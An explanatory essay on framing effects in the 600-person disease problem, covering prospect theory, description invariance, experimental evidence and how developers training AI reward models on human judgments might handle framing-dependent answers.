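# Framing-Dependent Human Judgments About Lives: Errors or Genuine Preferences for an AI to Learn

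## The same deaths described in two ways

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing supposedly identical facts differently. In the standard example, a disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a risky one. Most choose the certain outcome when the options are described in terms of lives saved, but most choose the risk when they are described in terms of deaths. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s over whether people who answer this way are making a mistake.

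The argument now matters in practice because developers train AI systems on human judgments. Value learning means inferring what an AI system should aim at from human choices, ratings or other behaviour. When the choices change with the wording, a developer has to decide what the system should learn from them. If respondents made a mistake, it doesn't show what they value, but if the two descriptions bring out different things they care about, discarding one set of answers loses information about their values.

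### The disease problem

The example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked students at their universities, Stanford and the University of British Columbia, to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people if nothing was done. The students had to choose between two programmes and treat the stated consequences as exact. One group read about lives saved (the saved wording, or gain frame in the literature) and another about deaths (the die wording, or loss frame).

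| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Saved wording, 152 respondents | 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is. Chosen by 28% |
| Die wording, 155 respondents | 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die. Chosen by 78% |

Both rows describe the same pair of programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. The programmes also save the same number of people on average, since a third of 600 is 200, so the expected number of survivors gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who dislikes taking risks with lives can reasonably choose the sure option, and someone who wants a chance of losing nobody can reasonably choose the gamble. But the shift in the majority's choice needs explaining, because only the wording changed.

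Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment did not show any individual contradicting themselves. But the share choosing the sure option was 50 percentage points lower under the die wording than under the saved wording. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure option under the saved wording and the gamble under the die wording. People who would switch are frame-dependent respondents, and those who would choose the same programme either way are consistent respondents. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so expertise offers little protection against it.

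### How prospect theory produces the reversal

Expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice under risk, gives each outcome a utility and weights it by its probability. It cannot explain the reversal, because 200 survivors have the same utility however they are described. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, the state they treat as neutral. The "saved" wording sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while the "die" wording sets it at no deaths, so every death is a loss.

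The other ingredient is the shape of the value that people attach to gains and losses. Each further unit matters a little less than the one before: the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same holds for losses. People also tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which is loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put both properties into a formula:

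v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^0.88 for losses

Here λ is the loss-aversion factor, with a median estimate of 2.25. If we ignore for now how people weight probabilities, the disease problem works out as follows.

| | Value of the sure option | Value of the gamble | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved wording | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | Sure option |
| Die wording | −λ × 400^0.88 ≈ −195λ | −λ × 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ −186λ | Gamble |

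The reversal comes from the curvature of the value function together with the moved reference point. Any exponent between 0 and 1 produces it, and an exponent of exactly 1 makes the options tie under both wordings. Loss aversion does not explain the reversal, although the die wording describes outcomes as losses. Under that wording λ multiplies both options and cancels, so the gamble wins whether λ is 1, 2.25 or 10. A respondent who read that 400 people will die and translated this into 200 survivors would keep the reference point from the save wording and choose the sure option both times.

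Probability weighting does not change which option is preferred under either wording, but it makes the preference for the gamble under the die wording considerably stronger. In the 1992 estimates, people treat a 1/3 chance of a gain as about 0.34 and a 2/3 chance of a loss as about 0.56. With these weights, the gamble is worth about 94 and the sure option about 106 under the saved wording. Under the die wording, the gamble is worth about −157λ and the sure option about −195λ.

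These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure what a life is worth to anyone. The estimates come from 25 graduate students who chose between sure sums and gambles for money, mostly a few hundred dollars or less. Even under careful conditions, when the students valued the same gamble again in a later session, the correlation between the two valuations averaged only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman regarded the theory as an approximate and simplified description. Because it only describes people's choices, it doesn't distinguish their errors from their values.

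### Description invariance

Tversky and Kahneman firmly held that people's choices should satisfy description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Five years after the disease problem appeared, their paper *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* ranked the four main assumptions behind expected utility theory by how hard they are to reject. They ranked cancellation lowest. This is the rule that a chooser should ignore any state of the world in which the options give the same result, and many theorists had already given it up. Transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) seemed to them open to question. They regarded dominance as essential: if one option is better in some state of the world and no worse in any other, a person should choose it. They ranked invariance highest, as a condition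 that every theorist accepts. Most theories do not list it as an axiom, because representing an option by its outcomes and their probabilities already assumes that the description makes no difference.

They defend the principle by arguing that describing the same outcomes differently gives nobody a reason to choose differently. In 1981 they had compared framing effects to a journey through mountains. A traveller who sees the relative height of two peaks seem to change as the road turns will conclude that some of these impressions are wrong, even without knowing how high the peaks are.

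Violations can also be costly, as another of their experiments shows. They gave 150 students two decisions at once: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss, which 73% chose, combine to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the sure loss and the risky gain, which combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, an outcome $10 better in either case. When a different group saw the combined amounts, everyone chose the better option.

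Here the experimenters could point to the worse choice and the students could see it. But in the disease problem, neither programme dominates the other when the two wordings are compared, and Tversky and Kahneman conceded that it is not obvious which preference a person should give up. On several occasions they showed both versions to the same people and discussed the conflict with them. They report that many still wanted to avoid risk in one version and seek it in the other, while also wanting to be consistent. They likened this to a visual illusion, which persists after the viewer knows about it. The comparison is apt as psychology but weaker as an argument about error, because measuring two lines settles which is longer, whereas decisions lack an objective standard of this kind, as Tversky and Kahneman had noted in 1981.

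So even someone who fully accepts invariance can conclude from it only that a frame-dependent respondent should change one of two answers, not which one. A developer therefore cannot use it to find the correct label for the disease problem. Not everyone now accepts the principle, either. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) dispute the 1990 claim by Tversky and two co-authors that it is "normatively unassailable".

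### Learning values from choices

Programmers cannot write down in advance everything an AI system ought to care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper on value learning by Nate Soares, explains that a machine does what its program specifies, which may fit poorly with what people intended. Soares considered how to build a system that learns what to value instead, for example from labelled data.

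Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known practical method of this sort. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, usually by asking people which of two responses is better, and use these comparisons to train a reward model to score preferred responses higher. Finally, they adjust the language model until its responses score well. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correct answers directly. No program can check whether saving 200 people for certain is better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, so the evidence on questions like this still has to come, directly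 or indirectly, from human judgments.

Most reward models rest on a simple picture of the person who judges. Every option A has a hidden score r(A), and people usually, though not always, choose the option with the higher score:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

The number β measures how reliably the person follows the scores. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the option with the higher score. A statistical treatment also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparisons can reveal only the difference between two scores, not their absolute levels.

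With β set to 1, the formula converts the 1981 percentages into differences in score between the sure option and the gamble. The sure option scores 0.94 above the gamble under the saved wording, where 72% chose it, and 1.27 below under the die wording, where 22% did. Combining the two sets of answers in equal parts puts it 0.12 below, which is close to a tie. The formula treats departures from the scores as noise, which would scatter answers around a single difference, but the wording shifts that difference by more than two units in a predictable direction. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, count framing effects among the systematic departures that models of noisy choice leave out.

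However, a reward model takes text as input, so if the training data contain both wordings, it can learn to score the sure option high under one and low under the other instead of learning the near-tie. Which result it learns depends on how the developer prepares the data.

### Reproduce, average or correct

Suppose a health ministry consults an AI adviser about the 600 people. The adviser could copy the human judgments, recommending the sure option to an official who writes about lives saved and the gamble to a colleague who writes about deaths. This assumes that each answer is right for its wording because the wording raises a consideration that should count. If that assumption is false, whoever writes the question in effect chooses the programme, perhaps without knowing it.

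A developer can instead average over the wordings and give each programme one score. This makes sense if both wordings distort a single underlying preference and the distortions roughly cancel, but the 1981 results don't show that they do. The average also depends on how often each wording occurs in the data. In an equal mix, 47% of answers favour the sure option, so the gamble scores slightly higher. If the saved wording makes up more than 56% of the questions, the sure option scores higher. The result is therefore somewhat arbitrary unless the developer has a reason for using a particular mix.

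Correcting the answers, or debiasing, means changing how one asks the question or adjusting the answers afterwards to remove a presumed error. It needs the strongest assumption, which is that people have a true preference and the developer can tell which answers hide it. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that bias can obscure a true preference, and they use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a given comparison reflects a bias. A suspect comparison gets a lower β and so counts for less in training. In their leading example, most people judge it more probable that a woman named Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Probability theory shows that this judgment is wrong, but no comparable theorem shows which answer is wrong in the disease problem.

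*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a document from Google DeepMind, lists risk aversion among the human biases that could make it harder for a reward model to capture people's real preferences, and mentions learning a model of such biases as an ambitious remedy. But a person can be averse to risking lives on reflection and as a matter of principle. Treating that aversion as a bias favors the gamble before anyone has shown that choosing the sure option is a mistake.

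All this assumes that respondents have a preference to find, but some whose answers change with the framing may have none. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should establish whether answers express preferences before asking how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated replies. On this view, some answers have no opinion behind them, while others express a preference that the respondent forms on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent.

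Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to an AI system is. They classed three pairs of requests as equivalent. When the same person rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other about 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. This evidence is suggestive, but the requests are less strictly equivalent than the two descriptions in the disease problem, where 400 deaths out of 600 necessarily leave 200 survivors. One reactor request asks for steps to raise reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown, so a rater might see a real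 difference between them.

Lives and risk clearly matter to respondents, so they are also unlikely to approach the disease problem without any relevant values. More plausibly, some of them form a preference as they read, or have incomplete preferences, meaning that their values do not rank the two programmes. In either case, correcting their answers would not recover a hidden preference, and averaging them would produce a score that matches nobody's view.

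Before choosing among these courses, a developer needs to check that respondents understood both descriptions the same way. If they didn't, their answers would look like a framing effect without being inconsistent. Experiments can then test whether a changed answer is a mistake, for instance by seeing whether people withdraw it after reading both wordings. Showing that the change expresses a value, perhaps the moral distinction between causing a harm and failing to prevent it, takes separate evidence, because an answer can survive one test for error and still have no value behind it. What to train on depends on these results. The trained system also needs its own test, because a language model can respond to wording in ways its developer never chose.

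## Collecting judgments that can be compared across wordings

A developer who gives people the disease problem in both wordings will almost certainly get different answers, but the difference may not be a framing effect. Respondents may have read the two descriptions as stating different facts, and so judged different programmes. They may have taken the wording as a hint about which programme the questioner favours. Or they might have changed their answers within a few days even if the wording had stayed the same. The developer has to design the questionnaire to separate these explanations, because nobody can do so afterwards from the answers alone.

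### Whether both wordings state the same facts

The disease problem describes its two options unequally. The gamble accounts for all 600 people in either outcome, but the sure option mentions only the 200 survivors in the saved wording and only the 400 deaths in the die wording. In 1995 the psychologist Anton Kühberger completed the sure option to read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". The framing effect disappeared, as McKenzie and colleagues recount. He also reversed the effect by mentioning only what would not happen. People who read that 400 "will not be saved" chose the gamble more often than people who read that 200 "will not die". DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, treats such results as evidence against prospect theory, which does not specify how people treat a phrase like "not saved"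 or what they infer about the people a description leaves out.

David Mandel, a psychologist at Defence Research and Development Canada, proposed in 2014 that respondents read the number as a minimum. People often use numbers this way in ordinary English. Someone who says they have $20 for a taxi may have $25. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the sure option may save more than 200 and so does better on average than the gamble. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the sure option saves at most 200, and the gamble does better on average. A respondent who wanted as many survivors as possible would then switch options between the wordings without being inconsistent.

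*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment that used the same problem, except that the 600 people lived in a war-torn region. After choosing, participants reported how they had read the number in the sure option: 64% said "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". When Mandel described both options fully, 24% reported reading the number as "at least" and 59% as "exactly", and the wording no longer affected choices.

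The comparison between readers is weaker than it looks because people reported their reading after choosing, so some may have settled on the reading that fitted their choice. People who read the numbers as exact may also differ from the others in other ways, such as being more comfortable with arithmetic. Randomly assigning people to different versions of the text avoids both problems. In 1996, Jou, Shanteau and Harris gave respondents a reason for the numbers, and the framing effect disappeared. Mandel later gave a similar reason, a vaccine supply sufficient for only 200 people. Most people then read 200 as a maximum (71%) and 400 as a minimum (64%), which made the two wordings consistent.

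A simpler change is to add the word "exactly". In Mandel's test with the standard text, 58% chose the sure option under the saved wording and 26% under the die wording. When he added "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *"Exactly"*, point out that this reduction in the framing effect was not statistically significant, with only about 38 people in each condition. They repeated the procedure with about 98 per condition and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" in a classroom version. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option under the saved wording and 25% under the die wording. Mandel welcomed the replication and published a reply. On these numbers, though, the "at least" reading cannot be the main cause of the effect. Adding "exactly" still leaves part of the 600 unmentioned,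 so the result does not address Kühberger's point about incomplete descriptions.

McKenzie and colleagues add that the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles with money, which show the same pattern. They cite two problems that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. One group imagined receiving 1,000, then chose between another 500 for certain and a 50% chance of another 1,000. The other group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Both problems have the same possible final amounts, yet most people chose the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second. Nobody expects a sure prize of 500 to turn out larger, so choices can reverse without any ambiguity about the numbers, although ambiguity may still add to the effect when the numbers refer to lives.

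The linguist Bart Geurts objected in 2011 that arithmetic is the wrong test of whether two descriptions mean the same thing. If they do, one can replace the other in a longer sentence without changing what the sentence says. But a person who calls it good that 200 people will be saved seems to contradict one who is glad about 400 deaths, although both are talking about the sure option. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this matters by itself, since it is unclear why a difference in meaning should justify a different choice if it gives the chooser no new information. Geurts's contrast may also depend on the reference point, because 200 survivors are good news to someone who expected none. A respondent who takes "will die" to mean "will be killed by the programme" has a better claim to have read a different problem, because that reading adds a fact about the cause of death.

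### What remains when the descriptions are complete

In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) varied which aspects of each option the text mentioned. DeKay then repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults. Each person saw one style of description throughout and made four choices, about a disease threatening 3,000 people, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives the share of all these choices in which people chose the gamble. Its descriptions are reworded to fit the 600-person problem.

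| What the options mention | Saved wording | Die wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard text: part of the sure option, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 |
| All of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 |
| "200 saved" against "2/3 chance that none are saved", or "400 die" against "1/3 chance that none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 |
| "400 not saved" against "1/3 chance that 600 are saved", or "200 do not die" against "2/3 chance that 600 die" | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 |

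Choosing which aspects of the options to mention can therefore triple the standard effect or reverse it. DeKay and Dou predict most of the pattern with a simple score. A description gets +1 if it mentions only the good aspect of an option, −1 if it mentions only the bad aspect and 0 if it mentions both. The gamble's appeal then depends on its score minus the sure option's score. For the standard text, this difference is 0 − 1 = −1 under the saved wording and 0 − (−1) = +1 under the die wording. In the third row of the table, the difference goes from −2 to +2, and in the last row from +2 to −2.

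With complete descriptions every score is 0, so this model predicts no framing effect, but a difference of about 10 points remained. DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". The complete sure option then still sounds slightly favourable under the saved wording and slightly unfavourable under the die wording. He estimated that the scores for such phrases should be multiplied by 0.61, which predicts a remaining effect 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 times as large as the standard one. The observed ratio of the percentages is 9.9/23.7, or 0.42. This agreement is weak evidence by itself because he fitted the factor to the same data, but the same factor also removed the unexplained effect in the 2024 samples.

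These results may be compatible with Kühberger's. The earlier experiments on complete descriptions were typically small, with fewer than 100 participants. If the true difference is 10 points, an experiment with 50 people in each group has about a one-in-five chance of finding it statistically significant. Complete descriptions may therefore have shrunk the effect until those experiments could not detect it, without eliminating it. DeKay's figures pool four topics, and the effect with complete descriptions was significant in only three of them, so a developer interested in lives should measure it for lives. For planning, the developer can assume that more than half of the usual difference comes from what the sure option leaves out.

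### How large an effect to expect

The 50-point gap found in 1981 is unusually large. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, Kühberger and colleagues found that 63% of people chose the sure option when the text described gains and 41% when it described losses, a gap of 22 points. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (2020), Wall, Crookes and colleagues found a gap of 16 points (71% and 55%) among 170 people. They raised the number of people at risk to 720 to make the proportions harder to calculate, and they asked participants to write down their thoughts before choosing, which may have changed the answers.

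Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, does not explain the effect. Steiger and Kühberger allowed for it in a 2018 meta-analysis of framing studies and estimated a standardised difference of 0.52. The Many Labs project, whose laboratories repeated the same experiments and reported every result, found 0.60, roughly the difference between 36% and 64%. In 2022, Im and Chen analysed a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and found 0.61 on a similar scale for comparing proportions. The 1981 percentages come to 1.05 on that scale.

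The effect is real and widespread, but a developer who plans around the 1981 figures will recruit too few people. An experiment needs about 63 respondents per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting DeKay's standard difference of 24 points, and about 330 per wording to have the same chance of detecting the 10-point difference that remains with complete descriptions.

### Whether the choice of words is information

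A listener can learn different things from two descriptions that state the same facts. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call descriptions logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. Descriptions are information equivalent only if the listener also learns nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. If the listener does learn something relevant from that choice, the wording leaks information.

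Their simplest example is a four-ounce measuring cup that holds two ounces of water. It is half full and also half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before. Suppose, to invent some figures, that speakers say "half empty" 70% of the time about a cup that used to be full and 30% of the time about one that used to be empty. A listener who thought the two histories equally likely and then hears "half empty" should put the probability that the cup used to be full at

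0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

The listener has learned something about the cup from the choice of words, and would be wrong to ignore it.

A speaker's wording can reveal their opinion in the same way. In a 1989 study by Duchon and colleagues, participants played supervisors who set the budget of a research and development team. They gave more money to a team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Sher and McKenzie later gave participants background on a team whose members and achievements were either remarkably good or remarkably poor, and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention successes when the team was good. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team, so a larger budget is a reasonable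 response, even though it looks like a plain violation of description invariance.

For this explanation to work, speakers must tend to choose a wording in certain circumstances, and those circumstances must justify the listener's response. McKenzie and colleagues know of no demonstration of both for risky choices, though they mention some suggestive findings from 2008. In the disease problem, the same wording describes both options, so an official who talks about lives saved may sound hopeful about the situation as a whole without giving anyone a reason to prefer the sure option to the gamble. To explain the problem by leakage, someone would have to show that speakers who favour the sure option tend to describe both programmes in terms of survivors.

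Leakage is a more serious worry for other training data, because annotators often rate a single response or policy, which resembles the research team more than the disease problem. In either case, a developer can test for leakage by choosing the wording at random and telling half of the respondents so. A randomly chosen wording carries no information, but respondents who don't know it was random may react as they would to an ordinary speaker's choice of words. If the difference between wordings is smaller among those who were told, leakage accounts for part of it.

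### How often people change their answers anyway

People also change their answers even when a question's wording stays the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when lives are at stake. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session consisted of 60 choices, and six scenarios came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions within two weeks.

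On average, participants gave an answer other than their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when some features favoured one patient and some the other. The disease problem is probably one of the harder cases, since its two programmes save the same number of people on average.

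These percentages need converting before they can be compared with results from a survey in which people answer each question twice. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability q, independently each time, their two answers disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 11% for q = 6% and 32% for q = 20%. The calculation somewhat overstates disagreement because it assumes everyone is equally unstable, but it shows that a quarter of respondents could change their answers even if wording had no effect. Keswani and colleagues also shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients at each repeat, so some of the changes may be responses to layout.

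Some of this instability has causes other than carelessness. It was greater for people who weighed more features. Some participants came to rely more heavily on the feature that mattered most to them, and their choices alone do not show whether this was fatigue or a considered simplification. Statistical models of a person's choices also differed more between sessions that were further apart. Researchers should therefore leave the same interval before a reworded question as before an identical repeat, or changes over time will look like effects of wording.

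Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting annotation responses into four kinds, each of which calls for different treatment.

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task demands it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever is prominent | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
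| Measurement artifact | The task failed, for instance because the person misread it | Repair the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person's values or tastes, which may still be unsettled | Train on it |

To tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in later sessions, varying the wording of equivalent items and randomising the order of presentation. Large changes on identical repeats suggest non-attitudes, and large changes between equivalent wordings suggest constructed preferences. PRISM, in which people score the responses of language models, is one of the few datasets with the necessary repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in it where someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts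 and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

The proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, not PRISM as a whole. The distinction between the first two kinds also depends on content. A changed score about a greeting counts as a non-attitude because people have little to prefer in a greeting. By that standard, almost every changed answer to the disease problem would count as a constructed preference, since deaths and risk give people plenty to consider. The classification is useful for cleaning data, but it does not show whether a constructed preference expresses a person's values.

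The choice of whose answers to remove can also matter a great deal. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, annotators with below-average inconsistency rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. They take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction and so does not average out. The pattern may instead arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering would then favour severe raters, whether or not their judgments are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model that developers train on the ratings.

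Repeating a question measures how stable a respondent's answers are, but it can't detect a misreading that the respondent makes every time. Someone who reads every number as a minimum could give one answer to the "saved" wording ten times and the opposite answer to the "die" wording ten times, which would look like a stable preference that depends on framing. Revealing the misreading requires changing the text or asking the respondent what it means.

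### Asking different people or the same people twice

Most experiments on the disease problem give each wording to a different group. This keeps the first answer from influencing the second, but it reveals surprisingly little about individuals. Let S be the share who choose the sure option under the saved wording and D the share who choose it under the die wording. The share of people who would answer differently under the two wordings is

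S + D − 2B

where B is the unknown share who would choose the sure option both times. With the 1981 figures, S is 72% and D is 22%, so B can be anything from 0 to 22%. Between 50% and 94% of the students were therefore frame-dependent respondents. With the averages from the 1999 meta-analysis the range is even wider, from 22% to 96%. The gap between the groups fixes only the lower end, and it cannot identify a single person as frame-dependent. A developer who wants to train only on consistent respondents needs both answers from the same people.

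McKenzie and colleagues report such an experiment, in which participants answered a slightly modified disease problem in both wordings, one after the other. The sure option was chosen by 71% under the saved wording and 55% under the die wording, and about 20% of participants showed a framing effect in their own answers. These figures cover only the 53% who answered a fairly difficult comprehension question correctly, so they may not hold for a less attentive sample.

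Ordinary instability alone might produce the 20% in the kidney figures, so the direction of the changes is better evidence of a wording effect. If the wording had no effect, about as many people would choose the sure option under the saved wording and the gamble under the die wording as would do the reverse. The 16-point gap means that the two groups were not balanced. If the 20% counts only changes in the usual direction, about 4% of participants changed the other way, a ratio of five to one.

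Asking the same people both wordings can hide an effect that would appear in ordinary use, because someone who sees the second wording a minute after the first may recognise the problem and repeat their answer to look consistent. Waiting several days and asking unrelated questions in between makes this less likely. Randomising which wording comes first also helps, because the first answers can then be compared between people who had seen only one wording. If the wording has a smaller effect within each person's two answers than between these groups, memory or a wish to be consistent is a likely cause.

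### A set of items for the 600 people

The following items put these checks together. The gamble keeps its standard text throughout, with both possible outcomes and their probabilities.

| Version | Sure option, saved wording | Sure option, die wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Exact | Exactly 200 people will be saved | Exactly 400 people will die |
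| Full | 200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved | 400 people will die and 200 people will not die |

Each respondent gets one version and answers it in three equally spaced sessions, seeing one wording twice in a row and the other once. The developer assigns the order at random from saved-saved-die, saved-die-die, die-die-saved and die-saved-saved. Each respondent therefore repeats the question once with the same wording and once with the other, after the same number of days. After the last session, respondents say whether they took the number in the sure option to mean "at least", "exactly" or "at most". With 660 people answering the full version, the first session would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The other two versions need fewer people if their effects are as large as usual.

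Suppose 1,000 people answer the full version. On the identical repeat, 120 of them change their answer, 60 in each direction. Across the two wordings, 220 change. Of these, 160 choose the sure option under the saved wording and the gamble under the die wording, and 60 do the reverse. Not all 220 should be counted as frame-dependent, because 120 people change their answer even when the text stays the same. The wording accounts for the difference between 160 and 60, which is 100 people, or 10% of the sample. One pair of answers cannot identify those 100 among the 160, so a developer who intends to treat them differently has to ask all 160 again under both wordings.

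Suppose also that the standard version shows a difference of 24 points, as DeKay found. Then 14 of those points come from what the standard text leaves out, and a better question would remove them. The other 10 are a framing effect in the strict sense, provided that the respondents who produced them read the numbers as exact and knew that the wording was assigned at random.

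## Testing whether a changed answer is a mistake

Some respondents understand both descriptions of the 600 people, know that chance decided which one they saw, and still choose the sure option when the outcomes are worded as people saved and the gamble when they are worded as people dying. To call this a mistake, a developer needs a standard that one of the two answers fails to meet. McKenzie and colleagues use a distinction that the psychologist David Funder drew in 1987 between an error, which departs from a norm in an artificial task, and a mistake, which is a wrong judgment with consequences in ordinary life. For example, when two identical tabletops are drawn at different angles, one looks longer because the visual system interprets the drawing as a scene with depth. The same process gives correct judgments of real tables. A framing effect in a questionnaire could likewise be an error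 that does no harm outside the questionnaire.

An AI adviser, however, would apply the questionnaire answers to real decisions, so the developer needs a way to assess those answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a violation of a principle as a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding the principle and what their choices imply. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, fully knew the chooser's aims and pursued them perfectly would choose differently. Researchers can apply Nielsen and Rehbeck's standard by explaining the principle and the implications to people and asking whether they stand by their choices. Improvability is harder to establish in the disease problem because it depends on the respondents' aims, which the developer is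 still trying to learn.

### Whether respondents disown their answers

Kahneman explained in 2000 that he and Tversky had stopped using theory to decide which problems are the same. Instead, they let the decision maker consider both problems and say whether the differences justify different choices. They were confident that respondents wish to be consistent, a claim Kahneman repeated in his 2002 Nobel biography. McKenzie and colleagues object that the evidence offered was only anecdotal. Kahneman and Tversky did not report how many people they had asked, or how many of those regarded their changed answer as an error.

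In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, the psychologist Deborah Frisch (1989) gave 31 students both versions of nine problems, with other questions in between. She then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way. In the disease problem, 65% had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% said the versions should be treated differently. The students did not consider every pair equivalent. Most said they would play more tennis with a painful elbow if they had paid to join a club, and most also thought the payment should make a difference.

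Ten per cent of 31 is three people, so at least 17 of the roughly 20 who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently did not stand by the difference. That supports Kahneman and Tversky. However, Frisch's students answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the sure option) to 10 (definitely the gamble), so some may have moved by a point or two without changing programmes, and people have little reason to defend so small a change.

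Her later experiments, published in 1993, gave weaker support. McKenzie and colleagues report that among participants who showed a framing effect on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and only 47% in the other said the two versions should be treated alike. If the 100 frame-dependent respondents in the earlier example of 1,000 people answered similarly, between 47 and 69 of them would consider their changed answer a mistake, and the rest would see nothing wrong with it.

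McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether arguments change people's views of framing effects. They drew on Paul Slovic and Tversky's 1974 proposal that if a principle is truly rational, people who understand it better should accept it more. After participants had answered the disease problem in both wordings, the experimenters showed them the two versions side by side, explained that only the description differed, and asked how reasonable it was to respond differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4, slightly on the reasonable side. It was 1.3 among the roughly 20% who had shown a framing effect and 0.1 among the others. Participants then read an argument for invariance, that only outcomes and probabilities matter, and an argument against it, that one can reasonably aim either to guarantee some survivors or to create a chance that everyone survives. The ratings hardly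 changed in either group.

Like the choices, the ratings cover only the 53% who passed the comprehension question about these two arguments. This filter makes it less likely that people ignored the arguments because they didn't understand them, but those who passed may be unusually willing to see both sides of a question.

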